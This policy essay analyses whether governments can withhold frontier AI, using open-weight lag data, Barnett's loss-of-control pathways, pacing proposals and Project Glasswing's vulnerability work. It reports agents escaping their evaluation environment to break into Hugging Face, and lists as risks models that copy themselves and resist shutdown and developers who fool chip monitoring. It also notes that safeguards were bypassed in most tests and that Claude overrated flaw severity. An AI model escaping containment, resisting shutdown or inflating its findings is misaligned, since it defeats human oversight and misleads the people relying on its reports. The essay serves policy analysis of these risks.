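In practice, followers have needed months, not years, to match leading models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on one index of general ability on 3 December. The leader, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

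The lag depends on when and how it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Other tests give longer lags. In April, CAISI put the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI compared its four-month average for early 2026 to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

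Open-weight models have lagged further behind in hacking ability, although the gap has narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require a model to plan over many steps.

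In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for about 20. But Kimi K3 did complete the network attack once in ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

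These lags may not predict what would happen if governments withheld the best models. As Leicht argues, followers may have caught up partly through distillation, which requires being able to query the model. A strict restriction could therefore make the lag longer than any measured so far. Nobody knows how much longer, because Chinese developers have had access to most leading American models while building their own.

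### How governments could lose control

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI. A halt is far more demanding than a limit on release, but many of the same events would undermine both.

The plan that Barnett wants to keep possible would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation. Governments would move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research, and check one another's compliance. The paper lists fifteen ways to lose this option, in four groups:

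- **Hardware.** Governments lose track of existing chips through smuggling and sales to many small buyers, chip production spreads to more factories, or developers learn to fool the monitoring.
- **Training limits.** Developers learn to train across many small clusters, or better algorithms let them build dangerous models with less computation than the limit allows.
- **Dangerous models.** A company trains a model capable of catastrophe, its weights get out, or a model becomes able to copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down.
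- **Politics.** Society comes to depend on AI, AI companies gain influence, or states refuse inspections.

Barnett considers five of the fifteen almost impossible to reverse: algorithmic progress, new approaches to building AI, and the three events involving dangerous models. Researchers can't be made to forget a better algorithm, for example. The political failures are mostly easier to reverse, because a government can change its mind about matters such as inspections.

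According to the studies that Barnett cites, algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about five chips after nine years if the factor is 3, or a single chip within three years if it is 60. No comparable improvement has made plutonium easier to produce, so chips are a much weaker basis for a lasting restriction than fissile material has been.

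A government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because developers save many copies during training and spread them across many machines. Barnett therefore thinks it is far easier to prevent the training of such a model than to contain it afterwards.

Nobody can say in advance when any of these changes will become irreversible. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, by tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and requiring developers to report what their models can do. The same uncertainty could justify almost any precaution, so the burden each measure imposes matters. Several of Barnett's measures impose a fairly light burden and would not keep AI from the public. Barnett would encourage small buyers to rent computing power over a network instead of buying chips, which would give them broad access while leaving the hardware where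 officials can find it.

### China's rules on release and export

An American restriction can't last long if China lets its own models spread. China already requires clearance for many public AI services. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

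The regulator is mainly concerned with what a model says. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test a model with at least 2,000 questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Political content is at the top of the standard's list of risks.

China's approval rules delay AI products without keeping the technology from the public. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. This experience suggests that a government can run a compulsory approval system for years if it approves most applicants. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so the rules do little to stop a developer from publishing model weights for foreigners to download.

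Export controls could do that. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

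China's draft is almost the reverse of Washington's June order. Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners' use of American models over a network, which China's draft would not restrict. The White House review reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, while China would require licenses to export new ones. Each government is restricting the kind of access in which its own companies lead.

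The controls will change little if Beijing approves nearly every open-source application, but they would still let it keep a future model like Kimi from leaving the country. Without Chinese models, the best open-weight model on Raschka's index would be Amazon's, and the lag would roughly double, from three months to six. An American restriction could then last longer, even if the two governments never discussed it.

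### What countries without access can do

The Atomic Energy Act shows how an excluded ally may respond. It ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. This pushed Britain to develop its own weapons, and it tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Its success helped it regain American cooperation in 1958.

Few countries could do the same with AI. Leicht, writing before the June restrictions, thinks middle powers can't build their own frontier systems today, though they should keep some ability to build as a fallback. They could instead trade for access. An allied country could offer an American company cheap energy and land for a data centre, in return for a contract that guarantees access to the company's most advanced models. If the company broke the contract, the country could cut off the power, leaving the company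 with an expensive data centre it couldn't run.

This bargain protects a country better against a company than against the US government. Anthropic had to obey the export order whatever it had promised its customers, and a contract might well excuse a company that breaks it to comply with the law. Leicht responds that American companies with large investments abroad would lobby against such an order. Lobbying takes time, so it would help more in a dispute lasting years than in one lasting weeks. Countries can also remove some of the reasons for excluding them. More secure data centres, for example, would reduce the risk that American companies' models are stolen when hosted there.

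Countries that are cut off can also use open-weight models, which are often cheap and can't be withdrawn once downloaded. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated attack with Claude Opus and estimated $46 for the same run with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Most office work would lose little by using a model three months behind the best.

Leicht disagrees that a good-enough model is sufficient, because firms compete with one another and defenders compete with attackers. The objection is strongest in cybersecurity, where the lag is longest. A country defending its networks with an open model would be at a disadvantage against the NSA or any state with a better model, though not against criminals who had downloaded the same one. It would also depend on Beijing for the next version and on its chip suppliers to run the current one.

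### Weeks, years or longer

An order against one hosted model can easily last weeks, as both American restrictions did in June 2026. Customers will wait that long, and rivals can't catch up so quickly. After a few months, customers will have moved to another supplier, and the company will have good reason to sue.

A ban on a particular ability can work until someone publishes an open model that has it. On current figures, that takes roughly half a year for hacking and less for general ability. The delay might be a year or more if trailing developers could no longer learn from the leaders' models and China stopped its own developers from publishing. A government could keep the ban in force after that, but the ban would only affect people who obeyed it.

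A rule that reserves whatever is newest could last for years, much as the military GPS signal has, but only if it left the public with something good enough and the reserved lead stayed short. If American companies could sell only year-old models while open Chinese models trailed the frontier by three months, anyone could download a model nine months ahead of what those companies were selling. Businesses would either use the Chinese models or press the government to change the rule. A permanent reserve of a few months would be much easier to defend, particularly if it covered only a few dangerous abilities.

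Withholding the most capable AI from the public for a decade would require controlling training everywhere, so the United States and China would have to reach an agreement while they still dominate the field. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the Americans and Soviets accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI inspectors would have a harder task because they would have to monitor research as well as chips, and better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a violator had to hide.

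## The case for a gradual transition, and the objections to it

The longer a restriction lasts, the bigger the step the public may face when it ends. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that big steps are dangerous and that people should get AI gradually, starting while the systems are weak. The argument has four premises:

1. Institutions such as schools, companies and regulators learn mainly from AI systems they can use.
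2. Early mistakes cost less, because early systems are weaker.
3. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.
4. Releasing AI does not speed up its development enough to cancel the gain.

The last premise matters because people could learn a lot from each release and still end up less prepared if the releases also brought dangerous AI several years closer.

### From GPT-2 to OpenAI's 2025 safety statement

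In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before it stopped making sense. The company withheld the full model and the code because it feared misuse. A few news outlets got a limited demonstration, according to Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version and then, months after the announcement, the full model.

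In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models through an API. About two years later, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. It had also found weaknesses in existing tests of language models, and believed it would have learned far less from research alone.

In its 2023 statement "Planning for AGI and beyond", OpenAI made gradual release its general policy. It argued that a gradual transition would give people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulations, and would keep humanity from having only one chance to get things right. But it accepted that releases could also help malicious users, disrupt society and accelerate "an unsafe race", and said it would significantly change its plans if these harms came to outweigh the benefits.

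In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believed the way to make each system safe was to learn from the one before.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and rejected this account. He wrote on X that OpenAI had already taken the gradual approach, releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons at each one. He said none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that the new account set up a burden of proof under which a company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

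Brundage's version fits the staged release of GPT-2 better. It also makes gradual release more cautious, because it includes holding a model back while people find out what it does. Mowshowitz (2025) points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that critics in 2019 wanted the full model published at once, when nobody knew what effect it would have. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI learned this while it could still stop the release.

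### Does learning require public release?

OpenAI's experience since 2020 is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the public needs to be involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It counted this as support for gradual deployment, although the public had not used the model.

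A company's employees can find many technical faults, but they can't show how schools will change their exams or how courts will treat evidence written by a machine. Public release therefore matters much more for social adjustment than for finding faults.

Early mistakes usually do less harm than later ones, provided that someone can correct them. Mowshowitz accepts faster releases when the company still runs the model and can withdraw it, but is more wary of publishing weights. Even a hosted model may cause some harm before the company withdraws it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them.

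The damage from mistakes may not stay small for long. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Withholding the agents from customers would not have prevented the attack, because it happened while OpenAI was evaluating them.

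### When abilities jump

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that gradual deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. Mowshowitz thinks there have already been several jumps, possibly including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He expects the worst case to be a jump in ability that stops safety methods from working and makes failures more dangerous at the same time.

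OpenAI partly accepts the objection. In its 2025 statement, it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which was heralded as a "generational leap", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such a leap is hard to reconcile with small steps, even if OpenAI released the model as soon as it was ready.

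Some lessons from gradual release should remain more useful than others after a sudden jump in capability. A filter tuned to one model may fail on the next, but officials who have handled one faulty model will know whom to call about another. The common scale for rating safeguard bypasses that Anthropic and others began after the Fable 5 shutdown would also apply to later models. Gradual release therefore prepares people to run institutions under pressure better than it prepares them to control a new kind of AI.

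### Does release speed up the race?

Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, a "starting gun". It greatly increased the use of language models and spending on them, and it helped turn OpenAI into a product company. People learned from ChatGPT, but rivals also started building competitors.

Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, calls the drawback "burning timeline", meaning that faster progress leaves fewer years for safety research. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, but by early 2023 they expected it in 2031. If they were right, researchers had 8 years left to learn to control it instead of 20. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

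He also doubted that OpenAI was being gradual, because even if its steps were small, people had no time to adjust between them. Under a gradual policy, a company would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

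Withholding a model from the public may now slow AI development much less than it might have in 2022. Amodei believes that progress has accelerated drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. A laboratory can use a model this way without selling it. Release still has some effect on the speed of development, because sales pay for chips.

Politicians have also made poor use of the time that gradual release gave them. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, Congress still had not passed a general law on AI releases. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But China had binding rules on public AI services within nine months of ChatGPT's launch. Slow legislation is therefore partly a political choice, and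 a longer transition would not necessarily produce a law before serious harm occurred.

### A year before the transition or a year during it

Some people who fear advanced AI have still wanted to build it quickly. They reason that safety researchers would learn more from a year with nearly dangerous AI than from a year with weak AI, because they could study the real problem. Alexander gives the example that researchers studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about controlling a language model.

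He reconstructs three ways in which speed now could provide more time later:

- **Keeping a lead.** Careful developers who stay two years ahead can slow down for two years when AI becomes dangerous. If they slow down now, reckless rivals will catch up.
- **Using up easy improvements.** If researchers find the best algorithms early, later progress will depend on building larger computers, which is slow and easy to notice. Otherwise, an AI slightly smarter than people might find those algorithms itself and improve very quickly on existing computers.
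- **Getting an early warning.** A frightening but limited accident might persuade governments to act. It would help much more five years before superintelligence than five months before.

The trade can be written as a simple condition. Let *b* be the years lost before the transition, *d* the years gained during it, *r* the value of a year during the transition compared with an earlier one, and *p* the chance that the extra time appears and people use it well. Speeding up is worthwhile only if

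*p* × *r* × *d* > *b*

Suppose developers give up three early years to gain one later year. The later year has to be worth more than three early ones if the plan is certain to work, and more than six if the plan has a 50% chance of working.

Alexander doubted every part of the plan. DeepMind and then OpenAI had each believed they were establishing a lead, but others had caught up. Most safety researchers he had spoken to already had plenty to study in existing models. The plan also required companies to give up profits at the decisive moment and governments to respond sensibly to an accident. Later time is also less valuable for work that takes years whatever the state of AI, such as training inspectors or replacing old hospital software, which people could usefully have started long before the transition.

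Amodei uses the same reasoning about time to argue for slowing down now. He thinks slowing down in 2023 to study the risks of AI agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, now is the time for companies to slow down as the plan required.

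The Hugging Face break-in was close to the early warning Alexander described. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. But eleven weeks after Amodei's call, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

### Overhang

A government that withholds AI models while laboratories keep improving them can create an overhang of unused capability. Whether this leaves society better or worse off depends on what people do during the delay.

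Suppose again that a laboratory's newest model scores 100 in January 2030 and that each January's model scores 10 points more. Until then, the best public model scores 90, which is also the most society can safely handle. If the laboratory releases every model at once, people take a year to learn to handle each one, so society is always 10 points short. Alternatively, a government could withhold every new model until January 2033 and then allow the release of the newest. The last three columns show the shortfall, the number of points by which the best public model exceeds what society can handle.

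| January of | Newest laboratory model | Yearly releases | Withheld, with no preparation | Withheld, with preparation worth 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2031 | 110 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2032 | 120 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2033 | 130 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

If society does not prepare, withholding gives it three safe years and then a shock four times as large as any it would otherwise have faced. Good preparation would avoid the shock entirely. To do at least as well in 2033 as it would with yearly releases, society has to prepare at 10 points a year, as fast as the laboratory advances. At 5 points a year, the shortfall on release would be 25 points.

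The yearly shortfalls also add up to 40. If harm were proportional to the shortfall, both policies would do about the same damage by January 2033. The overhang objection holds only if harm grows faster than the shortfall, which is plausible for attacks on infrastructure. Engineers from other regions can help repair one failed power network, but there may not be enough engineers to repair ten at once. But if a shortfall of 10 were enough for an irreversible catastrophe, yearly releases would be worse, because society would face that danger from the start.

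A government could reduce the shock by releasing the stored models one at a time. Four releases at three-month intervals would turn a 40-point step into four steps of 10, although people would have much less than a year to learn from each.

People can only prepare for AI capabilities they know exist. A hospital, for example, can't plan for an attack it doesn't know is possible. Secret progress inside a laboratory also creates political problems. Officials could publish what a withheld model can do, and roughly when they expect to release it, without giving anyone access. This would be much more useful for planning than anonymous reports of powerful models inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

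A delay also helps only if someone uses it to prepare. Software owners can use a few months to repair flaws, but workers and employers can do much less before they have tried a system. A delay is therefore easier to justify when a fairly small group has a definite task to finish than when millions of people have to adapt through experience.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace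 automated research* points out.

The signatories wanted government help because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by waiting six weeks, and all of it by waiting 90 days. If every company waited equally long, they would stay in the same order and all have more time for safety work.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, he outlined a law for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but he still opposed a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

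In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) summarises the proposed law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release. The June executive order lacked such a requirement. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, and a model that crossed certain capability thresholds would need matching improvements in safety. The law would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.

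The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could get longer over time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The longer waits could provide roughly the extra year Amodei wants, but the true gain would be smaller because researchers could keep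 working with older models during each wait.

David Sacks calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are seeking rules that protect them from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that big laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs but developers of small custom models cannot. According to Parekh, however, the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Most small developers would therefore be exempt, though a start-up that reached the frontier would be covered.

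A better reason for suspicion is that making everybody wait equally long preserves the existing order. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his second essay. The rise is consistent with investors expecting to benefit from the plan, although the share price had been volatile since the company went public.

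Sacks would leave any slowdown to the companies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants to hold them accountable through product liability rather than an approval system. Liability avoids giving officials a veto, but courts normally award damages after the harm, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should face both liability and regulation. A law could address much of the concern about regulatory capture by letting independent officials set the thresholds and by publishing the rules, which the White House has not done with its own framework.

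### Slowing development and slowing release

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wants the time mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Separately, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers to detect misuse.

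Delaying training and delaying release can postpone public access by the same amount, but delaying release also widens the access gap between insiders and the public. Suppose a laboratory expects to finish a model on 1 March and release it on 1 May. If it starts training six weeks late, it finishes on 12 April and releases on 12 June, so insiders still have the model for two months before the public. If it trains on schedule but delays the release by six weeks, the public also gets the model on 12 June, but insiders have had it for nearly three and a half months.

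| | Later training | Later release | A wait before using the model for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company gets the model | Later | On schedule | On schedule, but its successors come later |
| Public gets the model | Later | Later | On schedule, but its successors come later |
| Access gap | Unchanged | Wider | Unchanged |
| Main danger addressed | A model its developers can't control | Misuse by outsiders | AI improving itself faster than people can check |

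Delaying training also gives the public more time to adapt to the models it already has, while laboratories don't accumulate stronger unreleased ones. This avoids the overhang in the worked timeline, although chips and algorithms may still improve while a laboratory waits.

A government that can only block releases might speed up development for a while, because the laboratory could move chips from serving customers to research. The access gap could then grow much wider before lost revenue slowed the laboratory down.

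## Giving defenders access before everyone else

An access gap is most clearly useful in software security. If maintainers of important programs get a flaw-finding model before attackers have anything as good, they can repair the flaws first, and the eventual release will do less damage. Anthropic gave this reason for holding back Claude Mythos Preview when it announced its early-access programme for defenders in April (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It argued that similar abilities would soon spread to people who might misuse them, so defenders had to start at once. Willison (2026) agreed the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

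Giving defenders early access helps only if whoever controls the model chooses defenders whose work protects many people, and the access doesn't leak to attackers. The defenders also have to find the flaws attackers would otherwise use and get fixes onto users' machines before attackers catch up.

Giving more defenders early access makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200.

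### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use. Choosing software makers was sensible because one fix to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it.

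On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. They included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had largely lacked. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

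About 200 organisations is still a tiny share of the world's defenders. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. By October, the US government had gained a say over partner lists. That month, Anthropic expanded a separate programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that some defenders would gain little from access alone. Hospitals, for example, have tight budgets and small security teams, so they also need tools that fit their work and people to install them.

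### What defenders found and repaired

Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The programs' maintainers had fixed both by the launch.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

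Maintainers of other open-source software, many of them volunteers, patched flaws more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them by then, and they had patched 75. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By comparison, businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These businesses were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade volunteers to patch it.

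Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its work on open-source software, which showed these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before anyone has checked them | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including unchecked reports | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The security firm VulnCheck reached a harsher verdict from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but weren't marked as fixed. Garrity also found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September,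 while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates.

The ledger probably understates the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the dashboard's count of 629 patches includes those by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. The dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity (2026) wrote *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* in September, so it added 208 over roughly the period in which the ledger added 15. Repairs had continued, but maintainers had patched only about 12% of what Anthropic had reported.

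Dividing either figure by the 37,966 candidates is misleading. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checks it. Some turn out to be false alarms or duplicates.

The counts also omit most of what the partners did. KIberblick notes that when Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, the flaw never appears on the dashboard. Those repairs may be most of Glasswing's benefit, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the whole ledger marks as fixed. But outsiders cannot check them. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

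Other omissions make the programme look better than it was. A patch protects nobody until users install it, and the dashboard doesn't count installations. Claude also overrated the severity of the flaws it found. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

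VulnCheck and Anthropic both have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model. Figures from both show that people, rather than the AI, limited the pace. By October, reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service lets maintainers ask for reports directly, which removes one queue but gives them more checking to do.

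Bruce Schneier, a veteran security writer, also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, defenders could have done much of this work with public models. The stronger reason to restrict Mythos Preview is its larger lead in turning flaws into working attacks.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and gave a version with fewer safeguards to security researchers and organisations that it had vetted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* explains that they could use this version to hunt for bugs, study malicious software and analyse how attacks worked. The public could therefore use GPT-5.5 for ordinary work from the start, whereas Glasswing gave the public no access to Mythos Preview.

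The public loses much less under OpenAI's approach, but defenders get a head start only if the safeguards on the public version hold. Anthropic's approach doesn't depend on safeguards until the public release. In June, Anthropic adopted a design like OpenAI's, with Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for approved partners.

In September, OpenAI gave organisations in its Daybreak programme access to GPT-6 Astra only days before other customers. They could scan their software in that time but would have struggled to repair it, because serious open-source flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Defenders could get a longer advantage only from the cyber abilities that OpenAI reserved for trusted testers.

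### When attackers caught up

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and at first limited it to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai published the weights by early September, about five months after Glasswing began. In one test, the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

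Attackers could use GLM-5.3 without being on an approved list. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. It adds that defenders can use the model too. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but one was free to download after about three.

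Anthropic has since decided that, from January 2027, it will generally give maintainers 30 days rather than 90 to repair a serious flaw before publishing it. The company explains in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a flaw one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it no longer expects flaws to stay private for months. Publishing early risks informing attackers who had not found the flaw. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

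### How much a delay is worth

Suppose defenders and attackers have models that can find the same 1,000 serious flaws, but attackers get theirs *L* months later. Defenders repair *r* flaws a month, and a flaw counts as repaired only after users have installed the patch. When attackers get their model, 1,000 − *r* × *L* flaws are still open, or zero if defenders have finished.

| Repairs installed each month | Open if attackers catch up after 2 months | After 5 months | After 10 months |
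|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 960 | 900 | 800 |
| 100 | 800 | 500 | 0 |
| 200 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

A five-month delay mostly postpones the attacks if defenders make only 20 repairs a month. If they make 200, five months is enough to finish the repairs, and a longer delay would deprive the public of the model without repairing anything more. Doubling the repair rate does as much good as doubling the attackers' lag, and it is easier for a government to pay for more engineers than to slow down a foreign laboratory.

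If a government restricts a model for ten months and a rival publishes an equally good one after five, the last five months of the restriction mainly hurt defenders outside the approved group, who have to use the rival's model or have no such model at all.

Some real flaws are more dangerous than others, so defenders who repair the worst ones first will do better than the table shows. But an attacker may need only one open flaw to get into a network, so halving the number of flaws may not halve the number of successful attacks.

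Glasswing's repair rate varied widely between projects. Mozilla made 271 repairs in a single version of Firefox, which is closer to the table's bottom row. Other open-source projects look slower than the table's top row, and five months was much too short for them. By early September they had patched 421 of more than 26,000 candidates, though many candidates were minor or false.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

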